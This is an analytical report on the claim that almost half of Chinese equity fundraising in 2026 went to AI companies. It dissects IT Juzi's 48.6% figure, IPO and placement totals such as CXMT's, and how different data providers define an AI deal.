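# Share of Chinese equity financing flowing to AI companies in 2026

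## The reported figure and where it comes from

Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) through private share sales in the first half of 2026. That was 48.6% of all the money Chinese companies raised this way in that period, according to IT Juzi, a Chinese firm that keeps a database of start-up investment. AI companies accounted for only 22.5% of the deals (1,203).

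The wider public learned of a similar figure in August 2026, when a news report said that almost half of China's equity fundraising was going to AI. The report linked the fundraising to the central government's increased support for the industry after the American company Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos.

That short form of the claim omits the data firm, the period and the definition of "equity fundraising", so matching it to IT Juzi's 48.6% is an inference, though it seems a fairly good one. A journalist would naturally round 48.6% to "almost half", and IT Juzi's half-year report, published in early July, was still recent news in August. English-language outlets were also using the firm's data that summer. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) relied on IT Juzi for its robotics figures in July, and Yicai used the firm's data again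 for the AI total in September.

The August report's wording fits IT Juzi's figure less well, because "equity fundraising" ordinarily includes shares that companies sell on a stock exchange, and IT Juzi's percentage leaves those out. The reporter may have dropped the qualification or used a different calculation. Thairath Online, relaying Bloomberg's coverage, reported that Chinese technology companies had raised about $217 billion in two years through stock-market listings and bonds. That sum mixes shares with borrowing and has no total to divide it by, so "almost half" cannot come from it alone. If the August report used some other data set, what follows about the 48.6% applies to IT Juzi's figure and not necessarily to the report's.

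### What Mythos is

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (The Next Web, 2026) described it as able to find and exploit software flaws, which makes it useful for both defending and attacking computer networks. Chinese officials cannot access it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that they privately feared its use as an offensive cyber weapon while Xi Jinping was preparing to meet Donald Trump.

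After the Mythos preview, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek concluded that matching such models would take far more money for data and computing power than he had planned on, according to reporting by The Information that The Next Web summarised. Chinese AI companies also had official support, including a June move by the Shanghai Stock Exchange to admit those without much revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). IT Juzi's 48.6% figure covers the half-year starting in January, three months before the preview, so it includes money from both before and after it.

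### How a Chinese start-up raises equity

Equity financing is money a company raises by selling shares in itself rather than borrowing. The buyers become part owners. The company owes them no interest or repayment, so they profit only if their shares rise in value or pay dividends. This suits a business that spends heavily for years before it earns anything, since a bank has little reason to lend to one.

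A young company raises money in private rounds, issuing new shares each time to investors it chooses, such as venture capital funds, large technology companies or, often in China, funds with state money. The company and the investors first agree on what the company is worth, which determines how much of it the new money buys. Suppose they value a start-up at 900 million yuan and the investors put in 100 million. The company is then worth 1 billion yuan, including the new cash, and the investors hold 10% of it. When cash runs low, the company holds another round, at a higher share price if it has done well. Chinese data firms call the market for these deals the primary market.

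In 2026 AI start-ups had more bargaining power with investors than before. Yicai's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) quotes Cong Yonggang, a venture investor at Fosun Capital, who recalled that terms used to be easy for investors to negotiate. Start-ups now sometimes quoted him prices that depended on whether he signed within three days, seven days or a month. Benjamin Zhou of Jinqiu Capital said that some companies in his portfolio were pursuing two or three rounds at the same time although their fundamentals had changed little. IT Juzi's 1,203 deals may therefore involve fewer than 1,203 companies, since a start-up that closes two rounds in six months has done two deals.

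When an early investor sells its existing shares to a new investor, the proceeds go to the seller rather than the company, so the sale is not equity financing as the term is used here. Yicai lists such sales among the usual ways for investors to cash out, along with mergers and acquisitions, share buybacks and initial public offerings.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Chinese start-ups mostly choose between the mainland exchanges and Hong Kong. On the mainland, the process starts with tutoring, in which an investment bank coaches the company's managers in the duties of a listed company and reports to the local securities regulator. In August, Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) reported that ModelBest, a Beijing developer of AI models that run on the user's own device, had just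 entered this stage. Once listed, a company can raise more money by selling new shares, which is called a share placement.

A start-up's choice of exchange can affect its corporate structure. Many Chinese technology companies sit under a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier for foreign funds to invest. By spring 2026 some of these companies, including the AI developer StepFun, were under pressure to unwind that arrangement before listing. In *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, a Reuters story in The Standard, experts warn that the change could delay some listings and that a few companies might give up on an IPO because restructuring would cost too much.

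The 48.6% excludes money raised in IPOs, but the prospect of IPOs very probably influenced it. A fund that buys shares in an unlisted company usually has to sell them within a certain number of years, so it is more willing to invest, and will pay more, if it expects the company to be able to list by then. Caixin (2026) attributed part of the revival in private fundraising to investors' renewed confidence that they could sell their shares, after IPO channels reopened in 2025 and trading in Hong Kong picked up.

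### The companies most often named

The same five developers of large language models, the type of AI that writes text and computer code, appear in nearly all the coverage. Two of them had already gone public when IT Juzi published its report.

- **DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, lived for three years on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a $7.4 billion round. By late July, according to reports that Fortune (2026) relayed, it was already seeking more ahead of an IPO. Liang has kept control: WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company to him in August.
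- **Moonshot**, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its open-source Kimi K3 was climbing the international rankings in the summer of 2026, as DIGITIMES reported in *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). In May it was raising a large private round, according to Gu, Guan and colleagues, in *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*.
- **StepFun**, in Shanghai, builds general-purpose foundation models, meaning large models that other products can use for many different tasks. Much of its backing comes from the state. Gu and colleagues also have it raising a large private round in May.
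- **Zhipu**, which also goes by the name Z.ai, belongs to the same Beijing cluster as Moonshot. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a date that The Wire China (2026) records.
- **MiniMax**, in Shanghai, is the other listed company of the five. Its shares also trade in Hong Kong, as Yap (2026) notes in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*.

IT Juzi's AI share excludes the money Zhipu and MiniMax raised on the Hong Kong exchange in 2026, although most people would count that money as equity fundraising by Chinese AI companies.

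The AI category also includes more than language-model developers. Yicai, again using IT Juzi's data, reported 322 deals worth 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of the year in embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Most of the 1,203 deals involved companies little known outside China.

### The totals behind the percentages

IT Juzi reports that AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in 1,203 deals, or 48.6% of the money and 22.5% of the deals in the private market. "More than 300 billion yuan" is imprecise, but the report's AI amounts for each financing stage add up to about 308 billion. Dividing 308 billion by 0.486 gives a private market of about 634 billion yuan, or roughly $94 billion at the exchange rate Yicai used. Dividing 1,203 by 0.225 gives about 5,350 deals in total. Subtracting the AI figures from these totals gives the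 non-AI figures.

| January to June 2026 | Money raised (yuan) | Deals | Average deal (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 308 billion | 1,203 | 256 million |
| All other companies | about 326 billion | about 4,150 | about 79 million |
| Whole private market | about 634 billion | about 5,350 | about 119 million |

The average AI deal was about 3.3 times the size of the average non-AI deal. AI companies received 48.6% of the money in 22.5% of the deals, a ratio of 2.16. Other companies received 51.4% of the money in 77.5% of the deals, a ratio of 0.66. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 3.3. This figure is more reliable than the totals because it depends only on AI's shares of the money and the deals.

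AI companies raised almost half of the money in 22.5% of the deals because their rounds were larger on average. If they had raised the same average amount as other companies, their share of the money would also have been 22.5%. The larger rounds account for the other 26 percentage points, which is more than half of the headline figure. More than three in four deals went to companies outside AI.

Very large rounds pull the average of 256 million yuan above what a typical AI start-up raised. A round the size of DeepSeek's is worth nearly two hundred average AI deals. The median would be a better guide to what an ordinary company raised, but it cannot be calculated from the headline totals.

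The accuracy of the 634 billion figure depends mostly on the 308 billion figure. If the latter were 300 billion, the same division would give 617 billion, so an error of a few percent is easily possible. The number of deals is more precise, because rounding in the 22.5% changes it by only about a dozen either way.

The AI total has one outside check, and it is weak. *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), published by the Beijing Municipal Government in August, put the capital's share of national AI financing in the first half at over 30%. If 95 billion yuan is at least 30% of the total, the total is at most about 317 billion, which is consistent with the 308 billion figure. But the notice names no data firm, and IT Juzi's own figure for the city is 95.5 billion yuan. The municipality quite possibly took its number from the same database, in which case the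 match does not independently confirm the total.

The database also changes as deals come to light after the period in which they closed. IT Juzi's count for embodied AI was slightly higher in Yicai's article of 14 July than in the firm's own report of 3 July. A few late entries would hardly affect the description "almost half", but adding or reclassifying a single large round could shift the 48.6% figure by a percentage point or more.

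## Which fundraising is counted: private rounds and share sales on stock exchanges

IT Juzi's 48.6% covers private rounds only. It is calculated from 308 billion yuan for AI companies and 634 billion yuan for all companies, and both totals exclude IPOs, share sales by listed companies, and mergers.

Leaving out mergers makes sense because the buyer normally pays the target's existing owners, and the target gets no new money. IPOs and placements are harder to leave out, because a company that sells new shares on an exchange gets cash and new part-owners, just as it would in a private round. IT Juzi's data therefore support only the narrower claim that AI companies took almost half of the money that unlisted Chinese companies raised privately, rather than almost half of all China's equity fundraising.

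The difference was sizable in 2026 because companies raised a lot on the exchanges and AI companies were less prominent there than in private rounds. Companies raised about 253 billion yuan through IPOs on the mainland and in Hong Kong in the first half, equal to 40% of the size of the private market, and AI companies accounted for well under half of that IPO money.

### Deals near the boundary

The 48.6% excludes the Hong Kong IPOs of Zhipu and MiniMax in January. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026) puts MiniMax's proceeds at HK$5.5 billion, the ninth-largest Hong Kong IPO of the half-year. Zhipu is not among the ten largest, so it raised at most HK$5.4 billion, the amount raised by the tenth-largest. IT Juzi would have treated the same money as a private round if either company had raised it from the same investors a month before listing.

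The count also excludes any later placement by Zhipu or MiniMax. The measure therefore stops covering AI companies just as they become big enough to list. If DeepSeek and a few others go public, IT Juzi's AI share could fall even as AI companies raise more money than ever.

Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, listed in Shanghai in August, according to *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026). The 48.6% figure excludes its IPO both because it took place on an exchange and because it came after June.

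*China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Alibaba, which has been listed for years, raised about $10.2 billion in a share placement after its April–June quarter to pay for AI development. In that quarter, its capital spending rose 75% from a year earlier and its net profit fell 75%. The placement was larger than DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round, but IT Juzi's rule excludes it. It is also hard to classify, because the AI share depends on how a data firm labels the company rather than on what the company does with the money, and Alibaba earns much of its income from online shopping.

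IT Juzi counted the money that cornerstone investors put into Momenta, a developer of self-driving software, although its own rule should exclude such money. Before a Hong Kong IPO, a company often lines up cornerstone investors, large buyers who promise to take a certain amount of shares at the offer price. They pay as part of the IPO. IT Juzi probably included Momenta's cornerstone money because such a deal resembles a private round, with named investors committing stated sums before the shares trade. Adding IT Juzi's private total to an IPO total that includes Momenta would count that money twice.

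Treating cornerstone money this way more often could change the headline figure. Mainland IPOs have a similar arrangement called the strategic placement. In the July IPO of the memory-chip maker CXMT, strategic investors bought 14.4 billion yuan of shares. They included state pension funds, insurers, an Alibaba cloud subsidiary and investment plans for CXMT's staff. Adding a sum of that size to IT Juzi's first-half data as an AI deal would raise the AI share from 48.6% to about 49.7%.

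### How much CXMT raised

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers. Its IPO on Shanghai's STAR Market was by far the largest on the mainland in 2026, so the amount it raised matters for any total that includes IPOs. Reuters reported 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), while China Money Network's *CXMT's Record IPO Propels It to Become China's Largest Listed Company* (2026) gives 66.6 billion yuan ($9.8 billion). Deloitte China (2026), which assisted with the listing, gives both figures.

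The gap comes from an over-allotment option. This lets the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, sell up to 15% more shares than the planned number. CXMT's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), the listing announcement it filed with the exchange, sets out the terms:

- CXMT planned to sell 6.69 billion new shares at 8.66 yuan each, which comes to 57.92 billion yuan.
- The underwriters sold about 1.0 billion extra shares at the same price, for another 8.69 billion yuan. According to CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市网下初步配售结果及网上中签结果公告* (2026), its notice of the allotment results, these went to investors who applied online.
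- CXMT had not yet issued those extra shares. The strategic investors agreed to receive about 1.0 billion of their own shares later, so that the online buyers could have theirs on the first day of trading.
- The bank CICC, one of the underwriters, then had 30 days from the listing to find the missing shares. If the market price fell to 8.66 yuan or lower, it could use the extra cash to buy shares on the exchange, and CXMT would not get that cash. Otherwise, CICC could have CXMT issue new shares at 8.66 yuan and hand over the money.

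Whether CXMT raised 57.92 or 66.61 billion yuan depends on how its share price moved. The stock opened at 49.5 yuan on 27 July. By 17 August it was at a record high and the company was worth more than 4.1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *CXMT Tops 4.1 Trillion Yuan as AI, Memory Bets Drive Post-IPO Rally* (2026). With 66.9 billion shares outstanding, that is about 61 yuan a share, seven times the offer price.

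A late crash could not have changed the outcome. After a stock's first five days, the STAR Market limits daily falls to 20%. The price would have needed nine consecutive maximum falls to get from 61 yuan to 8.66, and at most seven trading days remained in the 30-day period. CICC therefore could not have bought shares that cheaply and needed CXMT to issue the full number of extra shares. This is an inference from the price and the rules, but another result is very unlikely.

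The payments recorded in the announcement also add up to the larger number, 66.61 billion yuan. Online investors paid 33.29 billion, institutions 18.82 billion and strategic investors 14.44 billion, and the underwriters bought the leftover shares for 0.06 billion, so all the shares had been paid for before trading began. Because all the shares were new, none of the money went to earlier shareholders.

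CXMT's proceeds were therefore 66.6 billion yuan, or $9.8 billion at the announcement's rate of 6.7972 yuan to the dollar. The $8.6 billion figure was correct on the day of the listing, before the option period ended.

### What companies raised on the exchanges

KPMG counted 79 mainland IPOs in the first half of 2026, which raised 100.5 billion yuan. Deloitte's *1H 2026 review and outlook of the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong* (2026) lists only about 70, which raised 69.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from real estate investment trusts, which KPMG includes and Deloitte does not. These funds own things like shopping centres or toll roads and pass the income on to their investors. Infrastructure and real estate made up 30% of KPMG's total, and subtracting that leaves about 70 billion yuan, almost the same as Deloitte's figure. The calculations below use Deloitte's total because a toll-road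 fund has little in common with a start-up raising money to grow.

Deloitte divides the 69.3 billion yuan among three exchanges: 30.5 billion in Shanghai, 27.5 billion in Shenzhen and 11.3 billion in Beijing. These figures include forecasts for the last days of June. CXMT's IPO a few weeks later raised nearly as much as the three-exchange total.

Hong Kong was much bigger. KPMG counted 85 IPOs there that raised HK$209.9 billion, or about 184 billion yuan. (This uses CXMT's yuan rate and KPMG's rate of 7.75 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, so one Hong Kong dollar is about 0.877 yuan.) Deloitte's figure is slightly lower, at HK$203.3 billion, because it leaves out offerings announced from 18 June.

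More than half of the Hong Kong money, HK$121.7 billion, went to 24 companies listed on both the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. For a company that listed on the mainland first, a Hong Kong IPO is effectively a later share sale by a listed company, but IT Juzi's rule excludes both IPOs and later share sales.

Chan, citing the data company LSEG, reports that companies raised more than $54 billion (about 367 billion yuan) in Hong Kong and Shanghai from January to late August. This total includes IPOs and secondary listings, but not fundraising in Shenzhen or Beijing.

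None of these totals includes a separate figure for AI, so the AI amount has to be estimated from its parts. Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, counted 27 Chinese AI-related companies that had gone public in 2026 by the time it published its analysis, 23 of them in Hong Kong. It used the definition of an AI company in US rules on outbound investment.

KPMG reports that Biren, which designs AI processors, raised HK$6.4 billion in Hong Kong, slightly more than MiniMax. Two companies that make memory-related chips also reached the top ten, Montage with HK$8.1 billion and GigaDevice with HK$5.4 billion. KPMG also reports that 13 companies raised a total of HK$29.8 billion by listing under Hong Kong's special rules for technology companies. Their businesses include AI models, robots, intelligent driving and drug discovery.

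On the mainland, technology, media and telecoms companies raised 36% of KPMG's total, or about 36 billion yuan. Much of that has only a loose connection to AI. HKC, which makes display panels, had the largest IPO in the group, at 8.5 billion yuan.

KPMG's category of "new economy" listings is an even worse proxy for AI because it also includes biotech companies that have no revenue yet. It accounts for HK$160.1 billion in Hong Kong, about three-quarters of the total.

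### The AI share with IPOs added, January to June

The wider AI share is the money AI companies raised in private rounds and IPOs, divided by the money all companies raised in both. The private-round amounts come from IT Juzi. The amount AI companies raised in IPOs depends on which companies count as AI, so there are two cases.

The low case counts only the listings of Zhipu, MiniMax and Biren, which Kharon singles out as prominent AI modelling and training companies. It excludes the few AI listings on the mainland. MiniMax and Biren together raised HK$11.9 billion. Adding the maximum of HK$5.4 billion for Zhipu gives HK$17.3 billion, or about 15 billion yuan.

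The high case also counts robots and memory chips, and is generous elsewhere:

- In Hong Kong it takes all HK$29.8 billion raised under the special technology rules, on the assumption that this includes Zhipu, MiniMax and Biren. Montage and GigaDevice bring the sum to HK$43.3 billion, or about 38 billion yuan.
- On the mainland it takes the whole 36 billion yuan for technology, media and telecoms, apart from two display makers. Removing HKC and Seeya, which raised 2.3 billion yuan, leaves about 25 billion.

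| January to June 2026, billion yuan | All companies | AI, low case | AI, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rounds | 634 | 308 | 308 |
| Mainland IPOs | 69 | 0 | 25 |
| Hong Kong IPOs | 184 | 15 | 38 |
| Total | 887 | 323 | 371 |
| **AI share** | | **36%** | **42%** |

Adding IPOs lowers the AI share from almost half to between 36% and 42%, because AI companies raised only 6% of IPO money in the low case and 25% in the high case. For example, the pig farmer Muyuan Foods and the drinks company Eastroc Beverage each raised more in Hong Kong than MiniMax and Biren did in the same period.

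To keep the combined share at 48.6%, AI companies would have needed to raise 48.6% of the IPO money, or about 123 billion yuan. In the high case, they raised only 63 billion. Adding the HK$23.1 billion IPO of the circuit-board maker Victory Giant, Hong Kong's largest of the half-year, would still leave the combined share at 44%.

The table treats every company that listed in Hong Kong as Chinese, which makes the total for all companies slightly too large. It could also count Momenta's cornerstone money twice if the company's IPO falls within the period. The low case is inconsistent because it excludes robot makers' IPOs but includes the private robot makers that IT Juzi counts as AI companies. Removing the 93.5 billion yuan for embodied AI from the AI total would lower the low case to about 26%. The 36% figure better shows the effect of the choice of market because it keeps IT Juzi's own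 definition of AI.

The range leaves out placements, in which listed companies sell new shares, because KPMG and Deloitte count only IPOs. Suppose placements raised another 100 billion yuan in the first half. The range would fall to 33–38% if none of that money went to AI companies, and the high case would rise to about 48% if all of it did. The real split is surely somewhere in between, so placements on this scale would probably not bring the share back to IT Juzi's 48.6%.

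### The AI share from January to August

With LSEG's total, the calculation can extend to late August and include CXMT and Alibaba. IT Juzi's half-year data stop in June, so this version assumes private fundraising continued at the same monthly pace with the same AI share. Eight months at that pace gives 845 billion yuan for all companies and 411 billion for AI companies.

The stock-market total starts with LSEG's figure of 367 billion yuan for Hong Kong and Shanghai. That figure probably excludes the 8.7 billion yuan from CXMT's over-allotment option, so the calculation adds it. Adding Deloitte's 39 billion yuan for Shenzhen and Beijing, which covers only the first half of the year, brings the total to about 415 billion yuan. Alibaba's placement adds another 69 billion yuan, although Alibaba may have completed it slightly after LSEG's cut-off.

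The low case keeps the same three AI listings. It leaves out CXMT because it is a memory maker and Alibaba because it is an online retailer. CXMT's listing announcement gives some support for leaving it out. The company said that AI was driving demand for DRAM, but that AI-related business had made up a fairly small part of its own revenue in 2023–2025. The high case counts both companies in full.

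| January to August 2026, billion yuan | All companies | AI, low case | AI, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rounds, at the first-half pace | 845 | 411 | 411 |
| IPOs and secondary listings | 415 | 15 | 130 |
| Alibaba's placement | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| Total | 1,329 | 426 | 610 |
| **AI share** | | **32%** | **46%** |

The range is now 14 percentage points wide instead of 6, and two companies account for most of that range. Counting CXMT as an AI company adds 5 points, and counting Alibaba adds another 5. Without Alibaba, the high case would be 41%.

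The assumption about private fundraising in July and August has a modest effect on the estimates. If the calculation includes none for those months, the low case drops to 29% and the high case barely changes, at 45%.

The share could be higher than 46%, because the high case leaves out the other AI listings of July and August, including Unitree's. Subtracting the first-half IPOs and CXMT from the stock-market total leaves roughly 95 billion yuan for all other summer listings. About 36 billion of that would have to go to AI companies to bring the share back up to 48.6%. This is possible under a very broad definition of an AI company. According to Chan, Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, had one of the year's largest Hong Kong listings, and an analyst could reasonably call it an AI supplier.

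The choice of placements, by contrast, overstates the AI share. The table includes Alibaba's because it was large and paid for AI, but omits placements by banks, manufacturers and other listed companies. Another 100 billion yuan of placements outside AI would lower the high case from 46% to 43%.

"Almost half" could therefore be roughly right for all of China's equity fundraising through August, but only if the definition of AI includes memory chips, Alibaba and probably data-centre suppliers. With the narrower definition, the share is closer to a third.

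## Which companies count as AI, and why data providers disagree

IT Juzi counts a funding round as AI if its database tags the round "artificial intelligence". This tag is separate from the database's industry categories, according to the firm's half-year report, *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元* (吴, 2026). A drug or car company can therefore also count as AI.

Selecting by tag probably gives a larger count than selecting by industry. In September the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported 1,101 AI deals in 2026, citing IT Juzi (覃, 2026, *半年融资2270亿*). That is fewer than the 1,203 IT Juzi had already reported for January to June. The smaller number may come from the industry category, though the newspaper gives no definition.

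A tag also applies to a whole round. If a maker of delivery vans raises 1 billion yuan and spends a third of it on self-driving software, the AI total rises by either the full 1 billion or nothing, depending on the tag. The private-market total includes the round either way. IT Juzi's exact AI total is 307.7 billion yuan, which puts the private market at about 633 billion. Every 6.3 billion yuan that changes label therefore moves the AI share by one percentage point.

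How analysts classify the best-funded companies greatly affects the AI share. 吴 lists the 20 companies past the early stage that raised the most. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot lead the list, but it also includes seven makers of humanoid robots, which together raised 28.2 billion yuan. Another group, which includes the self-driving companies Momenta and Cowarobot, the drug developer Helixon and the chip designer Sunrise, raised 25.9 billion yuan. An analyst who classified both groups under robots, cars, drugs and chips instead of AI would get an AI share of 40% from the same deals.

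Other providers classify companies differently. KPMG (2026) lists a $3 billion raise by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among China's AI investments in its figures on venture capital in Asia. ByteDance does not appear in IT Juzi's ranking, where that raise would have made it the third-largest recipient. Counting the raise as AI funding would lift IT Juzi's AI share to between 50% and 52%, depending on whether the private-market total already includes the money.

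The data company PitchBook sometimes applies the AI label even more loosely. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) lists a $2 billion round for Rokid, which makes augmented-reality glasses, as the largest Chinese AI deal of early 2026. The second-largest since 2023 is for AVATR, an electric-car maker. PitchBook put AI at 38.1% of Chinese venture investment from January to 12 April. If it had not counted Rokid as AI, the share would have been about 30%.

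Some databases assign labels like these by searching for keywords. The OECD's methodological note *Preqin data* describes one such procedure, which combines the data company Preqin's categories with an automated search of company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "autonomous vehicles". Start-ups seeking money during an AI boom have a reason to put such terms in their descriptions, so this method probably labels more companies as AI as the field becomes more fashionable.

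### Categories that overlap

IT Juzi also divides AI into categories. The infrastructure layer covers computing power, AI chips and software for training models, and the technology layer includes simulation and spatial algorithms. The AI-generated content category is mostly tools that make images and video.

| January to June 2026 | Money raised (billion yuan) | Compared with the AI total |
|---|---|---|
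| Large models | 159.9 | 52% |
| Infrastructure and technology layers | 106.8 | 35% |
| Embodied AI | 90.6 | 29% |
| AI-generated content | 59.6 | 19% |
| Sum of these categories | 416.9 | 135% |
| **All AI deals** | **307.7** | **100%** |

The categories add up to 109 billion yuan more than the AI total because a deal can belong to several of them. If a robot maker that trains its own model raises 2 billion yuan, the database can count the full amount under both large models and embodied AI, but the AI total includes it only once.

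The full overlap is larger because IT Juzi has more categories than these. 吴 puts the infrastructure and technology layers at 18% of the "aggregated" funds. Those layers total 106.8 billion yuan, which implies about 593 billion yuan for all the categories together. That is almost twice the AI total, so each yuan is counted in about two categories on average.

Some of the double counting must involve the biggest model developers. The AI-generated content category raised 59.6 billion yuan in about 84 deals, judging by its average deal of 710 million. The video and image companies among the 20 best-funded raised only 6.8 billion of that. The other 80 or so deals must therefore have averaged about 660 million yuan, compared with roughly 130 million for AI deals outside the top 20 companies. The simplest explanation is that the category also includes DeepSeek, StepFun or Moonshot.

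Any single category can be compared with the AI total or subtracted from it. About half of the AI money went into deals labelled as large models, and deals not labelled as embodied AI raised 217 billion yuan.

Because a deal can count in two categories, adding or subtracting their totals gives only a range. Large models and embodied AI sum to 250.5 billion yuan, but the combined value without double counting could be anywhere from 159.9 billion, if every embodied AI deal also counts as a large-model deal, to 250.5 billion, if none does. The breakdown also cannot show how much went to "AI software" or "AI hardware", because the same round can count as both.

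The percentages in IT Juzi's report need care for the same reason. The two layers' share of the AI total is 35%, and the 18% given for them is a share of the inflated sum. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot raised 93 billion yuan, which is 30% of AI financing and about 15% of the private market, not 30% of the whole market's financing as 吴 says.

### The share under narrower definitions

These figures allow several narrower versions of the AI share. All of them use the same private market of 633 billion yuan.

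| What counts as AI | Money raised (billion yuan) | Share of the private market |
|---|---|---|
| Everything IT Juzi tags as AI | 307.7 | 48.6% |
| Everything except embodied AI | 217.0 | 34% |
| Everything except embodied AI and the infrastructure layer | 144.5–217.0 | 23–34% |
| Large models only | 159.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot only | 93.0 | 15% |

Counting only large-model companies gives a share of about 25%, roughly half the headline figure. This share is the closest match if "AI" means companies that build chatbots and the models behind them.

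Even 25% is probably too high if "AI" means only general-purpose model developers. Apart from the three leaders, the large-model category contains about 220 deals worth 66.8 billion yuan. They averaged about 300 million yuan, more than twice the average for AI deals outside the top 20 companies, so the category probably includes some well-funded robot or video companies. In 21st Century Business Herald's own database, for example, the five best-funded "large model" companies include the robot maker AI² Robotics and AISphere, which develops video-generation tools. The share for general-purpose model developers is therefore probably between 15% and 25%.

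The wide definition still makes sense for studying the industry as a whole, since a humanoid robot needs a model to control it and a model developer needs chips. But someone reading that "almost half of fundraising is going to AI" could easily miss that this includes robots, drugs and self-driving cars.

### What other providers count

At least four other sources published totals for Chinese AI funding in 2026. Zhidongxi, a technology news site, compiled its own list of large deals, and *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？* (杨, 2026) describes it. 21st Century Business Herald used its venture-capital database. DealStreetAsia, a news and data company that covers private investment in Asia, published its total in *Startup funding in Greater China in H1 surpasses all of 2025* (2026). PitchBook also published a total. The dollar amounts below are converted at CXMT's July rate of 6.80 yuan to the dollar.

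| Provider | Period in 2026 | Scope | Minimum deal | AI money | AI deals | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Juzi | January–June | Private rounds tagged AI, including robots, chips and self-driving | None | 307.7 billion yuan | 1,203 | 48.6% |
| Zhidongxi | January–June | AI companies, with a narrower scope on robots and chips | 100 million yuan | 126.2 billion yuan | 77 | No market total |
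| 21st Century Business Herald | January–June | AI and its applications, with some share sales by listed companies | None stated | About 227 billion yuan | 1,595 | No market total |
| DealStreetAsia | January–June | Start-ups in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, with embodied AI separate | None stated | $12.7 billion (86 billion yuan) | 162 in April–June | 27% |
| PitchBook | 1 January–12 April | Venture deals | None stated | $9.1 billion (62 billion yuan) | 286 | 38.1% |

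The newspaper's article counts 3,297 deals in the year to June 2026, but its 227 billion yuan figure covers only the first half of 2026.

The largest total is five times the smallest. PitchBook's total is low partly because its data stop in April, before DeepSeek's round. The other four totals cover the same six months, but IT Juzi's is still 3.6 times DealStreetAsia's.

Dividing one provider's AI total by another's market total gives a meaningless share. DealStreetAsia puts all start-up fundraising in Greater China at $46.8 billion for the half-year. IT Juzi's AI total is about $45 billion, so dividing it by DealStreetAsia's figure would put AI companies' share at 97%.

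### Why the totals differ

**Scope and minimum size.** IT Juzi's AI total is 181 billion yuan higher than Zhidongxi's. 杨 attributes the difference to IT Juzi's wider scope, which includes embodied AI and chips, and to its inclusion of deals below 100 million yuan. These small deals could explain more than half of the gap but not all of it, because IT Juzi's 1,126 additional deals would total less than 113 billion yuan even if each had raised just under 100 million. At least 65 billion yuan must come from larger rounds missing from Zhidongxi's list. By IT Juzi's count, Momenta raised about 9.7 billion yuan and the robot maker X Square 6.3 billion, yet neither is in Zhidongxi's top five, where the fifth entry raised 3.5 billion.

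21st Century Business Herald includes money raised through IPOs and share placements, which IT Juzi's rule excludes. Its list of big deals for the year to June includes 7.2 billion yuan for the Hong Kong-listed robot maker UBTech, 4.2 billion from the IPO of the chip designer MetaX, and a 3.2 billion share placement by the memory company Demingli.

Funding for embodied AI is hard to measure even when counted separately. TMTPost's *With 46 Billion Yuan Pouring into China's Embodied Intelligence Sector in YTD2026* (2026) reports 46 billion yuan, about half of IT Juzi's 90.6 billion for nearly the same period. 覃 reports 59.7 billion yuan for robots and embodied AI over a full twelve months.

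**Some providers omit large rounds or record smaller amounts for them.** 21st Century Business Herald counted a third more AI deals than IT Juzi but about 81 billion yuan less funding. At least 16 billion yuan of that gap comes from DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot. IT Juzi reports that the three raised 93 billion yuan in six months, while the newspaper reports less than 77 billion in twelve months for the same three plus AI² Robotics and AISphere.

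**Undisclosed amounts.** Chinese start-ups often announce that they have raised "tens of millions" or "several hundred million" yuan without giving an exact figure. A data firm has to either estimate the amount or count the deal but leave its value out of the total. PwC's *China M&A 2026 Mid-Year Review and Outlook* (2026) takes the second approach, including deals with no disclosed value in its deal counts.

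Most of the AI deals in PitchBook's data seem to have no known amount. Spreading its $9.1 billion total over all 286 deals gives about $32 million each, but Tng and George report an average of $199 million, probably because they average only the deals with a known amount. If so, there were about 46 of these, and the other five-sixths of the deals added nothing to the total. Including estimates for them would raise PitchBook's total, though probably not by a huge amount, because the biggest rounds tend to get reported.

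21st Century Business Herald describes its total as an estimate of disclosed funding. More cautious estimates for small rounds may explain part of the remaining gap with IT Juzi, but the published figures are not detailed enough to test this.

**Announced and completed rounds.** The databases PwC uses record deals when companies announce them, and some of those deals later fall through. Companies can also announce a round weeks after receiving the money. The model developer ModelBest said it had raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half, but Zhidongxi's ranking leaves out ModelBest's latest round because it was announced on 15 July. Including it would have put ModelBest in the top five.

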